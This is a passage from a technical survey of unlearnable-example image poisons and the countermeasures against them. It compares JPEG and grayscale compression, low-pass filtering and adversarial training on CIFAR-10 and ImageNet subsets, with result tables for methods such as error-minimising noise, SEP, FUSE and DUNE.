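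Neither test is decisive alone. Projection removes whatever the linear classifier finds, which on adversarial poisons is ordinary image features instead of the perturbation, so its failure there does not rule out a linear shortcut. A good score with a new last layer does not prove that a poison contains real features either. Random noise that is the same for every image of a class contains none, yet a network trained with it reached 66.8% once its last layer was replaced. The network had learned useful features in the first few passes over the data, before it settled on the noise, and later training destroyed them. The same happened with autoregressive noise. The steady improvement under adversarial poisoning is therefore better evidence of real features than the 70% score itself.

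Sandoval-Segura and colleagues take the last-layer results as a warning about privacy, since a model with low test accuracy may still have absorbed information about the protected pictures. That concern is fair, but the absorbed information is of little practical use to the trainer. Fowl and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 10% of the clean images, the same number as in the last-layer test, reaches 82.3% accuracy.

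### Mutual information

The counterexample led Zhu and colleagues to look for a property common to all working poisons. They chose mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right]$$

Here Z stands for the features the trained network computes from clean images and Z′ for those it computes from poisoned images. If the two were independent, the fraction would always be 1 and the mutual information 0. The claim is that a poison works by lowering the mutual information.

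Mutual information is hard to estimate for lists of hundreds of numbers, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions, estimated the mutual information of each pair of projections from histograms, and averaged the results. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MI-UE is their own method.

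| Training data | Test accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.5% | 0.712 |
| Random noise | 94.1% | 0.675 |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.2% | 0.640 |
| NTGA | 23.1% | 0.613 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 11.2% | 0.587 |
| Autoregressive noise | 17.4% | 0.562 |
| MI-UE | 10.0% | 0.497 |

Across the poisons tested, the rank correlation between the fall in accuracy and the fall in mutual information was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For linear separability, the correlation was 0.03 when measured on the perturbations and 0.28 on the perturbed images. Mutual information is clearly the better predictor, though autoregressive noise is an exception, since it has less mutual information than adversarial poisoning but does less harm.

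MI-UE follows from an upper bound that Zhu and colleagues prove, assuming that the poisoned features of each class roughly follow a normal distribution. The part of the bound that a protector can influence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Y\left[\log\det\Sigma_Y\right]$$

where Σ_Y is the covariance of the poisoned features in class Y. The more tightly the features of a class cluster, the lower the bound. MI-UE therefore alternates between training a surrogate on the perturbed images and adjusting the perturbations so that the surrogate's features become more alike within a class and less alike between classes. It works even at half the usual perturbation bound, leaving 10.5% accuracy at 4/255.

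The correlation supports this explanation less than it seems to, because low mutual information may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Zhu and colleagues measure the features after training, and any network that has learned to predict the label from the perturbation will give a clean picture and its perturbed copy different features. Their theory does not settle this. It gives an upper limit on the error on clean images, and that limit rises as mutual information falls, but a higher limit does not guarantee a larger error.

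Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening on mutual information. When they added a penalty on it to the error-minimising objective, accuracy fell from 24.2% to 15.6%. For adversarial poisoning, accuracy had little room to fall and went from 11.2% to 10.0%. These results suggest that lowering mutual information is a good way to design poisons, but they do not show what the network learns from them. The relabelling and last-layer experiments are more informative about that.

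### Linearisation

Liu and colleagues return to linear patterns, with a different claim. They argue that poisons make a deep network behave more like a linear model, and that this stops it from learning the complex features it needs. Their method, perturbation-induced linearisation (PIL), uses a linear classifier f trained on the clean images as its only surrogate. It minimises

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\text{uniform}\big)$$

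and releases x − δ. The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the perturbation alone, and it is low when f can read the label from δ. The second measures how far f's prediction on the released image is from giving every class the same probability, so minimising it hides the content that a linear model could use. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on the shortcut. They subtract δ, so the trainer's network has to learn a negative relation between the perturbation and the label.

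Networks trained on some poisons nearly ignore the picture and classify by the perturbation. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding to each clean test image a perturbation taken from a random training image, then checking whether the trained ResNet-18 gave the label of the picture or of the perturbation. It gave the perturbation's label 96.4% of the time when trained on data poisoned with PIL, 99.5% with autoregressive noise and 88.5% with NTGA.

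The evidence for linearisation is more indirect. In a network that is close to linear around an image, the slope at the image predicts the loss some distance away, so the single-step attack FGSM should work well. Liu and colleagues therefore use the accuracy lost under FGSM as a measure of linearity. They trained networks on mixtures in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the images carried PIL perturbations. At 50%, an FGSM attack of 1/255 lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 45.3%. The same attack lowered the accuracy of a network trained only on clean data from 87.7% to 59.7%, so the poison added about 16 points to the drop. At the same proportion and attack size, all eight poisons they tested increased the drop, by between 9.6 points for self-ensemble protection and 25.4 for adversarial poisoning.

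The ranking fits their hypothesis poorly, because self-ensemble protection produced the smallest extra loss even though it was the strongest poison in their CIFAR-10 comparison. The large loss under adversarial poisoning also has a simpler explanation. That poison teaches a network to rely on non-robust features, which small perturbations can reverse whether or not the network has become more linear.

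## Compression before training

Networks trained on these poisons usually learn from changes of at most eight steps per pixel value, and ordinary image compression removes detail of about that size. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) therefore proposed image shortcut squeezing (ISS), which converts poisoned images to grayscale, compresses them as JPEG, or does both, before a network is trained on them. At the time, researchers widely believed that no practical countermeasure existed, because adversarial training, the strongest one known, takes far more computation and lowers accuracy on clean data.

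### Spatial frequency and the surrogate

Spatial frequency describes how quickly a pattern changes across a picture. A sky that fades slowly from light to dark has a low frequency, and a chequerboard of single pixels has the highest possible frequency. Liu, Zhao and Larson looked at the perturbations from twelve poisons and found that their frequency depended on how long the surrogate had trained.

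Five of the poisons use a surrogate in an early stage of training: DeepConfuse, NTGA, error-minimising noise, robust error-minimising noise, and ShortcutGen, which trains a generator against a network with random parameters. Their perturbations are smooth patches that differ strongly between the red, green and blue channels. Four others use a fully trained surrogate and produce fine-grained patterns: TensorClog, the loss-lowering perturbations of Tao and colleagues, adversarial poisoning and SEP.

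Liu, Zhao and Larson explain the difference with the frequency principle, an earlier finding that networks tend to fit the smooth parts of a function first and the fine parts later. Perturbations computed against a surrogate early in its training would then exploit low frequencies, since the surrogate has learned little else. To test this, they made perturbations against a surrogate after 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 passes over the data, some raising the loss and others lowering it. Both kinds became finer as the surrogate trained longer, so training time seems to matter more than the objective. The paper shows this in pictures and does not measure the spectrum. SEP also does not fit the explanation perfectly, because a few of its checkpoints come from early in training.

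The remaining three poisons need no surrogate, so their designers choose the pattern directly. Yu and colleagues' synthetic block noise is low-frequency, while autoregressive noise has a fine texture. The one-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each image by a large amount, which Liu, Zhao and Larson treat as an extreme case of high frequency.

### What grayscale and JPEG remove

Grayscale conversion replaces the three colour values of each pixel with one weighted sum, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, and copies it to all three channels. A perturbation that adds 8 to the red value and subtracts 4 from the green one changes the sum by only 0.04, so it practically disappears. A perturbation that adds 8 to all three channels raises the sum by 8 and remains intact.

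JPEG separates brightness from colour and cuts each into blocks of 8 by 8 values. It writes every block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, ranging from a uniform block to a fine chequerboard, and rounds the coefficient c of each pattern to a multiple of a step size q:

$$c' = q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q)$$

The steps are larger for finer patterns, and they grow as the user lowers the quality setting, which runs from 1 to 100. A perturbation within 8/255 can change the brightness coefficient of the finest pattern by at most 53. At quality 90, the standard step for that pattern is 20, so a change of 53 is rounded to 60 and survives. At quality 10, the step is 255, and the change is rounded to zero unless the picture already contains a lot of that pattern.

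Smooth perturbations survive JPEG better. Brightening a whole block by 8 grey levels changes the coefficient of the uniform pattern by 64, and the rounding step for that coefficient is only 80 even at quality 10. The rounded value therefore changes in about four blocks out of five, though by 10 grey levels instead of 8. JPEG rounds colour more coarsely than brightness, and most software also halves the resolution of the colour channels first, so strong compression damages smooth coloured perturbations too.

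Liu, Zhao and Larson confirmed that compression removes the pattern poisoned networks use. A ResNet-18 trained on adversarial poisons classified perturbed test images with 100% accuracy, and one trained on error-minimising noise reached 99.9%. When they compressed the perturbed test images first, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 11.9%, close to random guessing.

### Twelve poisons on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, Liu, Zhao and Larson trained a ResNet-18 for 60 passes over fully poisoned data. They compressed the training images, with JPEG set to quality 10, and tested on clean, uncompressed images. Nine of the poisons use the usual bound of 8/255. For the synthetic and autoregressive noise, the limit is on the overall size of the perturbation, and for the one-pixel shortcut it is on the number of changed pixels.

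| Training data | No countermeasure | Grayscale | JPEG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.68% | 92.41% | 85.38% | 83.79% |
| DeepConfuse | 16.30% | 93.07% | 81.84% | 83.09% |
| NTGA | 42.46% | 74.32% | 69.49% | 69.86% |
| Error-minimising noise | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% | 83.06% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 25.44% | 92.84% | 82.28% | 83.00% |
| ShortcutGen | 33.05% | 86.42% | 79.49% | 79.21% |
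| TensorClog | 88.70% | 79.75% | 85.29% | 82.43% |
| Tao and colleagues' loss-lowering perturbations | 71.54% | 61.86% | 85.45% | 82.94% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 8.17% | 9.11% | 83.87% | 81.94% |
| SEP | 3.85% | 3.57% | 84.37% | 82.18% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 19.07% | 82.47% | 83.01% | 79.05% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.28% | 34.04% | 85.15% | 82.81% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 36.55% | 42.44% | 82.53% | 79.10% |

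Grayscale works best on all five poisons made with early surrogates, but it does almost nothing against adversarial poisoning or SEP, whose effects JPEG reverses. TensorClog barely harms the network at this bound, so compression only lowers accuracy.

JPEG at quality 10 is also a good choice for a trainer who doesn't know which poison the data contain, since it gives at least 79% test accuracy on every poison except NTGA. Adding grayscale makes little difference on average, but it guards against smooth coloured perturbations that might survive JPEG.

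Compression also lowers accuracy on clean data, and JPEG takes the ResNet-18 from 94.68% to 85.38%. The network trained on adversarial poisons comes within two points of 85.38%, so compression removes nearly all of the poison's effect. The trainer still ends up about eleven points below a network trained on clean, uncompressed pictures. Grayscale lowers accuracy by only about two points, so error-minimising noise is very weak protection against a trainer who recognises it. Compressing the test images as well, to match the training images, didn't reduce the loss of accuracy. With JPEG, accuracy on clean data fell further, to 79.56%.

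On CIFAR-10, training with ISS takes one seventh as long as adversarial training and recovers slightly more accuracy on average. The largest difference is on the one-pixel shortcut, where adversarial training reached only 14.41% accuracy. JPEG compression also brought four other convolutional networks to between 82% and 84% accuracy against adversarial poisoning.

### How strong the compression has to be

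Liu, Chen and Zhang, whose linear method appears in the previous section, repeated the JPEG test three years later with their own training recipe. The first figure in each cell of this table comes from Liu, Zhao and Larson, and the second from Liu, Chen and Zhang.

| JPEG quality | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 93.1% / 91.0% | 22.0% / 25.8% | 12.0% / 20.1% | 8.1% / 12.2% |
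| 70 | 91.9% / 89.7% | 42.2% / 44.2% | 57.5% / 64.8% | 59.1% / 64.1% |
| 50 | 90.8% / 87.9% | 54.2% / 55.1% | 78.0% / 78.7% | 82.3% / 83.1% |
| 30 | 89.5% / 87.7% | 70.5% / 70.9% | 84.8% / 84.0% | 87.6% / 87.1% |
| 10 | 85.4% / 83.9% | 81.5% / 80.9% | 83.9% / 83.1% | 84.4% / 82.4% |

The two groups' results agree closely, which is unusual in this literature. Light compression leaves the poisons mostly intact, and fine-grained poisons fail sooner than smooth ones as quality drops. Quality 30 works better than 10 against adversarial poisoning and SEP because it removes their perturbations while keeping more of the picture. The retest also confirmed the grayscale results, with 89.2% for error-minimising noise, 19.4% for adversarial poisoning and 9.6% for SEP.

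Images can also undergo moderate compression for reasons unrelated to poisoning, for example when a website re-encodes its users' uploads. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reports that JPEG at quality 75 raised accuracy by 38% on average across four kinds of perturbation, while accuracy on unprotected images stayed stable. Protected images that pass through such a site may therefore lose much of their protection before any trainer sees them.

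### Where compression recovers less

JPEG compression lowers accuracy more when a task has more classes. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on clean data from 77.44% to 57.79%. Training on data poisoned with SEP or autoregressive noise gave an accuracy of about 3%, which JPEG raised to about 58%. Compression again removed nearly all of the poisons' effect, but accuracy was still almost twenty points lower than with clean, uncompressed data.

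A larger perturbation bound, such as 16/255, might be expected to help the protector. At that bound, error-minimising noise limited the network's accuracy to 60.85% with grayscale and 63.44% with JPEG. These figures are uncertain, because a later experiment in the same paper gave 80.60% and 84.32% for the same noise and bound. Robust error-minimising noise limited accuracy to 42.85% with grayscale and 76.59% with JPEG.

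The larger bound made no difference to the fine-grained poisons. JPEG still brought adversarial poisoning and SEP back to 84%, partly because a perturbation of 16/255 can change the finest brightness coefficient by only about 105. That is less than half the step of 255 at quality 10, so JPEG usually still rounds the change away.

Compression was much less successful on larger images. Liu, Zhao and Larson trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on a fifth of the images from 100 ImageNet classes.

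| Training data | No countermeasure | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.04% | 58.24% | 58.20% |
| Error-minimising noise | 31.52% | 49.78% | 49.88% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 11.12% | 44.70% | 18.16% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 24.64% | 24.30% | 44.74% |
| Synthetic separable noise | 26.32% | 31.42% | 30.78% |

JPEG compression recovers about twenty points of test accuracy against adversarial poisoning, but accuracy stays more than thirteen points below that of a model trained on JPEG-compressed clean data. JPEG recovers only seven points against robust error-minimising noise. Image size may be part of the reason. An 8-by-8 JPEG block covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image but well under a hundredth of an ImageNet image at the usual training size. A pattern that repeats every thirty pixels varies little within one block, so JPEG keeps most of it.

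Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested their method DUNE on a hundred ImageNet classes. Robust error-minimising noise kept accuracy to 24.2% with JPEG and 41.6% with grayscale. With synthetic separable noise, accuracy recovered to about 50% or slightly more under either countermeasure, well above the 31% in the table. It is therefore unclear how well synthetic noise protects large pictures, but robust error-minimising noise resisted JPEG in both sets of experiments.

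### Low-pass filtering

A trainer can also remove fine detail directly. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, and a low-pass filter keeps only those below a chosen frequency, called the cutoff. Liu, Zhao and Larson found Gaussian smoothing, a common low-pass filter, of little use, but their test was far too weak to be informative because they used a standard deviation of 0.1 pixels, which leaves an image practically unchanged.

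Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested low-pass filtering with a normalised cutoff frequency of 0.5. Filtering lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 90.4%. When the training data was poisoned, filtering raised accuracy from 13.5% to 54.2% for synthetic separable noise and from 13.3% to 42.0% for the poison in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*. Cai and colleagues conclude that existing perturbations act mainly at high frequencies.

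Their own figures for error-minimising noise don't support such a general claim. Low-pass filtering raised accuracy only from 16.4% to 23.6%, as expected if the noise is low-frequency. The noise also survived a filter that removes low frequencies, which left accuracy at 10.5%. The version they tested uses similar patterns for all images of a class, and those patterns evidently contain usable signals at both low and high frequencies. The synthetic noise is harder to reconcile with Liu, Zhao and Larson's description of it as low-frequency. The network may rely partly on the sharp edges between the noise's blocks, which a low-pass filter blurs.

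### Training the poison against compression

A protector who expects compression can include it in the optimisation. JPEG's rounding step has zero gradient almost everywhere, so PGD cannot optimise through it directly. Liu, Zhao and Larson replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation and used this differentiable JPEG in the search for error-minimising noise. They did the same with grayscale, which needs no approximation. The table gives the resulting accuracy at two perturbation bounds.

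| Poison | Bound | No countermeasure | Grayscale | JPEG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to grayscale | 8/255 | 17.81% | 16.60% | 76.71% | 74.16% |
| Adapted to JPEG | 8/255 | 17.11% | 89.18% | 83.11% | 82.85% |
| Adapted to both | 8/255 | 48.93% | 46.29% | 69.48% | 66.26% |
| Adapted to grayscale | 16/255 | 10.01% | 12.14% | 50.14% | 52.07% |
| Adapted to JPEG | 16/255 | 21.63% | 64.83% | 68.21% | 81.22% |
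| Adapted to both | 16/255 | 19.71% | 22.68% | 28.94% | 30.51% |

At the usual bound, adapting the poison to grayscale helps only against grayscale, and adapting it to JPEG doesn't help at all. The poison adapted to both resists compression somewhat better but loses much of its strength against a trainer who uses no countermeasure. Liu, Zhao and Larson say that the results at 16/255 follow the same pattern. The last row is a considerable exception, since no countermeasure in it brings test accuracy above 31%, but its bound is twice the usual one, which makes the perturbation easier to see.

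Two other adaptations failed. The first enlarged the blocks of the synthetic noise to 16 by 16 pixels and made the three colour channels equal, which should have protected it from both forms of compression. A network trained on the result reached 93.01% accuracy with no countermeasure, so the changes had destroyed the poison. The second averaged the perturbations from error-minimising noise and adversarial poisoning to cover low and high frequencies at once. Grayscale left accuracy at 18.9%, but JPEG restored it to 84.6%. This is not surprising, since strong JPEG removes each of the two perturbations when they are used alone.

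The JPEG adaptation may have failed because of how it was implemented. Liu, Zhao and Larson optimised for a single quality setting and suggest that a protector may need to use several. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* reports that using differentiable JPEG at quality 75 substantially improved resistance when the trainer used other quality settings. *When Priors Backfire* reports that its method, BAIT, kept accuracy near chance over a wide range of qualities, even when the trainer started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The protection weakened at quality 10, which the paper considers acceptable because compression at that level visibly damages the picture. But a trainer only needs pictures that a network can learn from, and compression at quality 10 lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by about nine points.

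Linear patterns resist moderate compression better than adversarial poisoning does. In tests by Liu, Chen and Zhang at quality 50, their linear method kept accuracy to 50.9% and synthetic separable noise kept it to 34.7%, compared with about 79% for adversarial poisoning. They suggest that linear separability makes a poison more robust. At quality 10, however, accuracy with the two linear poisons rose to 76.7% and 79.3%.

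### Spreading the perturbation over the spectrum

Cai and colleagues designed their method, also called FUSE, so that no single band of frequencies carries the poison. A generator network produces the perturbation δ for each image, and training lowers

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(T(x+\delta)),y\big)-H(\delta),\qquad H(\delta)=-\sum_{u,v}P(u,v)\log P(u,v)$$

- T applies a Fourier transform, deletes a randomly chosen band of frequencies and turns the result back into a picture. Each training step draws a new band.
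- f is the surrogate and y the correct label. As with error-minimising noise, the generator makes the label easy to predict, here from what remains of the picture.
- P(u, v) is the share of the perturbation's energy at frequency (u, v). The entropy H is high when the energy is spread evenly, and subtracting it rewards that spread.

A further term splits each perturbed picture into a low and a high half. It trains the generator so that the surrogate makes the same prediction from the low half as from the high half, which carries the stronger signal. A similarity penalty limits how much the high half distorts the picture.

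After low-pass filtering, a ResNet-18 trained on FUSE images reached 10.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and four other architectures reached between 10.2% and 10.5%. FUSE needs the random deletion of bands, without which accuracy after filtering rose to 57.35%. Accuracy rose only to 15.13% without the entropy term, and to 17.00% without the term that links the two halves. Even at a bound of 2/255, FUSE held accuracy after filtering to 15.53%.

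Cai and colleagues also applied JPEG and a low-pass filter together. Accuracy was 10.98% at quality 90, 25.41% at quality 50 and 54.56% at quality 10, where clean data gave 82.24%. On CIFAR-10, FUSE therefore keeps accuracy near random guessing only under light compression, although they describe it as doing so over a wide range of qualities. FUSE protected the data much better on a hundred ImageNet classes, where accuracy was between 2.8% and 9.5% at every quality from 10 to 90.

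The comparison leaves out grayscale conversion, which is a serious gap. Spatial frequency and colour are separate properties, so a perturbation can cover every frequency and still consist mostly of differences between the colour channels. Cai and colleagues tested FUSE against adversarial training and a learned method of removing perturbations, but not against purification with diffusion models.

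### Adding a colour shift

DUNE, by Wang and colleagues, combines two perturbations that fail under different countermeasures. The pixel part pushes each image towards a wrong class with PGD, as in SEP. The colour part adds a constant to each of the image's red, green and blue channels, and all images of a class share the same three constants.

Particle swarm optimisation, a search that needs no gradients, finds these three numbers. Each of ten candidate settings moves repeatedly towards a mix of the best setting it has found and the best that any of them has found. A shift scores well if it makes a group of pretrained checkpoints predict the chosen wrong class without changing the pictures too much.

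The shift is uniform across the picture, so it changes only the average of each JPEG block, the component that JPEG preserves best. The table shows how the two parts complement each other for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All three versions use five checkpoints.

| Perturbation | No countermeasure | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel part only | 12.77% | 9.82% | 80.65% |
| Colour part only | 20.70% | 64.44% | 31.93% |
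| Both parts | 12.54% | 11.85% | 31.18% |

In the main comparison, averaged over three runs, a network trained on DUNE-poisoned images reached 10.2% accuracy when the images were first converted to grayscale and 28.9% when they were first compressed with JPEG. With SEP, the accuracies were 9.7% and 81.1%. On a hundred ImageNet classes, DUNE limited accuracy to 14.7% with grayscale and 7.9% with JPEG.

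A trainer who knows about the colour shift can undo much of it by normalising each colour channel in every picture, since subtracting a channel's average also removes a uniform shift. When Wang and colleagues did this and then applied JPEG compression, the ResNet-18's accuracy recovered to 68.0%, which is 11 to 14 points lower than with the same treatment on six other poisons. They tested grayscale and JPEG only separately, although Liu, Zhao and Larson recommend using them together against an unknown poison. They also didn't test DUNE on partly protected data or when the trainer fine-tunes a pretrained classifier.

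The comparison with other poisons also favours DUNE because its colour shift can exceed the usual bound of 8/255, which its pixel part obeys. The search penalises a shift for its overall size only once the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality, falls below 20 decibels. That corresponds to a typical change of about 25 steps out of 255, three times the usual bound. Two other measures of visual similarity also restrict the shift, but neither sets a fixed limit on how much a pixel value can change. Some of DUNE's resistance to compression may therefore come from making larger changes to the images.

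### Changing the content instead of the pixels

The diffusion-autoencoder method of Meerza and colleagues adds no pixel noise, so compression has less fine detail to remove. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on its images reached 17.2% accuracy after JPEG compression, 18.1% after WebP or HEIC (two newer image formats), and 14.0% after grayscale conversion. With error-minimising noise, accuracy recovered to 45.2% under the same JPEG setting and 83.2% with grayscale.

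Meerza and colleagues don't state the JPEG quality, but their figure for error-minimising noise gives a rough idea of it. In the two sets of tests above, JPEG compression restored accuracy against that noise to about 43% at quality 70 and 81% at quality 10. Meerza and colleagues therefore probably used much milder compression than Liu, Zhao and Larson recommend. They also tested mean and Gaussian filters, which left accuracy at about 13%, but they didn't test grayscale and JPEG together.

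## Adversarial training and augmentation

Compression works when the trainer correctly guesses what kind of pattern the protector added, whereas adversarial training requires only that the perturbation be small. If it is, the clean version of each picture lies close to the released one, so the trainer takes each released picture and trains the network to give the right label to every image near it.

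Mądry and colleagues popularised the method as a way to make networks resist adversarial examples after training. It replaces the ordinary training loss with

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\rho}L(\theta,\hat x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

where x̂ᵢ is a released image and ρ is the trainer's own bound. For every batch, the training program runs a few PGD steps against the current network to raise the loss, then updates the parameters on the resulting images. The trainer's perturbations therefore change as the network changes, while the protector's stay fixed.

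A network trained normally on adversarial poisons misclassifies the clean originals, even though each lies within 8/255 of a poisoned image the network classifies correctly. Adversarial training searches that same neighbourhood for images the network misclassifies and trains on them, so a rule that works only on the poisoned images keeps producing a high loss.

### Tao and colleagues' theorem

Tao and colleagues prove that the method lowers a ceiling on the loss the trainer cares about. Suppose the protector moved no image by more than ε and left the labels alone. Then, for any classifier,

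$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]}_{\text{loss on clean images}}\ \le\ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,y)\Big]}_{\text{adversarial loss on perturbed images}}$$

where 𝒟 is the clean population and 𝒟̂ the perturbed one. The trainer can compute the right-hand side without ever seeing a clean image.

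The proof treats two populations as lying within ε of each other if one can pair up their examples so that both members of every pair have the same label and differ by at most ε. It then takes three steps:

1. This distance is symmetric. If the perturbed population lies within ε of the clean one, the clean one lies within ε of the perturbed one.
2. The clean population is therefore one of the populations near the perturbed data, and its loss can't exceed the loss of the worst of them.
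3. To build the worst population, an adversary moves each example separately to the worst point within its reach. The inner maximisation in adversarial training does exactly this.

The argument holds for any measure of distance between images and any poison that stays within the bound, including poisons not yet designed. But the limit it places on the error may be high, in which case the theorem guarantees little. The theorem also concerns whole populations, and Tao and colleagues leave open how large the error can be when the trainer has only a finite sample.

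The trainer also has to guess ε. If ρ is smaller than ε, some clean images may lie outside the neighbourhood and the guarantee no longer holds. If ρ is larger, the guarantee holds, but the upper bound is looser and the network loses more accuracy than necessary.

In practice the trainer's guess need not be exact. Tao and colleagues limited the ℓ2 norm of their poisons (the square root of the summed squared changes) to 0.5 and varied the trainer's bound. The best bound was about 0.25 for poisons with a separate perturbation for each image and about 0.4 for optimised class-wise patterns. A bound of about 0.1 was enough against a random pattern shared by all images in a class.

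### The two-class example again

In the two-class example from the section on the bilevel problem, the more damaging poison shifts the mean of each weak feature by 0.02, from 0.01 to −0.01. Suppose the trainer now uses adversarial training with the same budget.

A positive weight on a weak feature hurts the classifier, because the feature points the wrong way in the poisoned data. A negative weight hurts too, because the trainer's own adversary can shift the feature's mean from −0.01 back to 0.01. The best weight is zero. The classifier then uses only the robust feature and is right 84.1% of the time on clean data, however many weak features there are.

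The other poison raises the mean of the weak features to 0.03. The adversary can then reduce the mean only to 0.01, its original value, so the robust classifier keeps the weak features and weights them almost as the best clean classifier would.

| Weak features | Clean data, ordinary training | Reversed, ordinary | Reversed, adversarial | Strengthened, ordinary | Strengthened, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
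| 10,000 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| 40,000 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 84.1% | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Adversarial training protects the classifier from the reversed features but loses the accuracy that the weak features could have contributed, which is 8 points in the first row and almost 15 in the second. Adversarial training on clean data would lose the same amount, because an adversary with a budget of 0.02 can reverse a mean of 0.01 there too.

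### Results on CIFAR-10

The same pattern appears with real images. Fowl and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on their class-targeted poison, and it reached 7.25% accuracy with ordinary training and 83.01% with adversarial training, against 94.56% with ordinary training on clean data. Tao and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 to test several poisons at a bound of 8/255, including an adversarial poison similar to that of Fowl and colleagues but made with 100 PGD steps.

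| Training method | Clean images | Adversarial poison | DeepConfuse | Loss-lowering perturbations | One random pattern per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.62% | 15.70% | 15.76% | 61.35% | 10.12% |
| Random noise added to images | 94.26% | 17.32% | 17.10% | 63.36% | 27.56% |
| Adversarial training | 85.18% | 84.18% | 82.84% | 86.74% | 84.57% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 87.43% | 86.05% | 85.51% | 88.98% | 87.78% |

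Friendly adversarial training is a variant that stops each attack soon after the network misclassifies the image. Random noise of the same size barely helps, so the gain comes from searching for the worst perturbation.

The clean column is the right comparison for the two adversarial rows because adversarial training lowers accuracy by more than nine points even on clean data. The poisons lower it by at most two or three points more, and with the loss-lowering perturbations, accuracy is slightly higher than with clean images.

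### Whether the cost protects the data

Protectors reply that adversarial training still leaves the trainer worse off. Huang and colleagues report that it reaches about 85% accuracy on their error-minimising noise, roughly ten points below ordinary training on clean data. Chen and colleagues add that it takes several times as much computation. In Tao and colleagues' recipe, seven PGD steps come before each parameter update, so an update takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

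Adversarial training reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on the full ImageNet falls from 76.13% to 47.91% under adversarial training on clean images, a drop few trainers would accept, and they expect poisoned images to lower it further.

However, these figures come from trainers who use a large bound. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) varied this bound, ρ, while keeping the poisons at 8/255. The table shows the resulting accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

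| Trainer's bound ρ | Clean images | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisoning | NTGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 16.27% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 41.53% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 85.13% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 89.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 88.96% |

Adversarial training with a bound of only ρ = 1/255 brings a network trained on adversarial poisons within 2.5 points of the accuracy of ordinary training on clean data. The poison in this test was fairly weak, since Fowl and colleagues' version reduced the same architecture to about 7% accuracy, and a stronger one might need a larger ρ. But every poison in the table fails by ρ = 3/255, with a loss of five to seven points of accuracy. On a hundred ImageNet classes, training with ρ = 1/255 gave 75.14% on adversarial poisons, against 80.66%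 for ordinary training on clean images.

Adversarial training therefore reduces accuracy much less than one would infer from the 83% figure, at least against these poisons. It still requires extra computation, and a trainer who doesn't know the best ρ may have to try several values, though JPEG compression is an option that takes less computation on CIFAR-10.

### Noise that anticipates adversarial training

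Error-minimising noise fails under adversarial training because a low loss on the released image doesn't guarantee a low loss on its neighbours. Fu and colleagues therefore build the trainer's attack into the search for the noise:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta^u_i\|_\infty\le\rho_u}\ \max_{\|\delta^a_i\|_\infty\le\rho_a}L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta^u_i+\delta^a_i,\,y_i)$$

- δᵘ is the protective noise, which the protector releases, with bound ρᵤ.
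- δᵃ is the perturbation that a trainer using adversarial training would add, with bound ρₐ.
- The outer minimisation trains the surrogate, as with ordinary error-minimising noise.

The protector looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the simulated trainer has perturbed the data to raise it as much as it can. Fu and colleagues call this robust error-minimising noise.

The protective bound ρᵤ must be larger than ρₐ. Otherwise the simulated trainer can choose δᵃ = −δᵘ, which restores the clean image, so the protector can never bring the loss below its value on clean data. This is Tao and colleagues' theorem from the protector's side, where a poison can survive adversarial training only if the trainer's bound is too small to reach the clean image.

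Random crops and flips destroy noise made this way. Fu and colleagues fix this by averaging the gradient over several random transformations of each image, with a separate attack for each transformation. When ρₐ and the trainer's bound were both 4/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the protected images reached 48.16% accuracy when the noise was made with the averaging and 89.41% when it was made without it.

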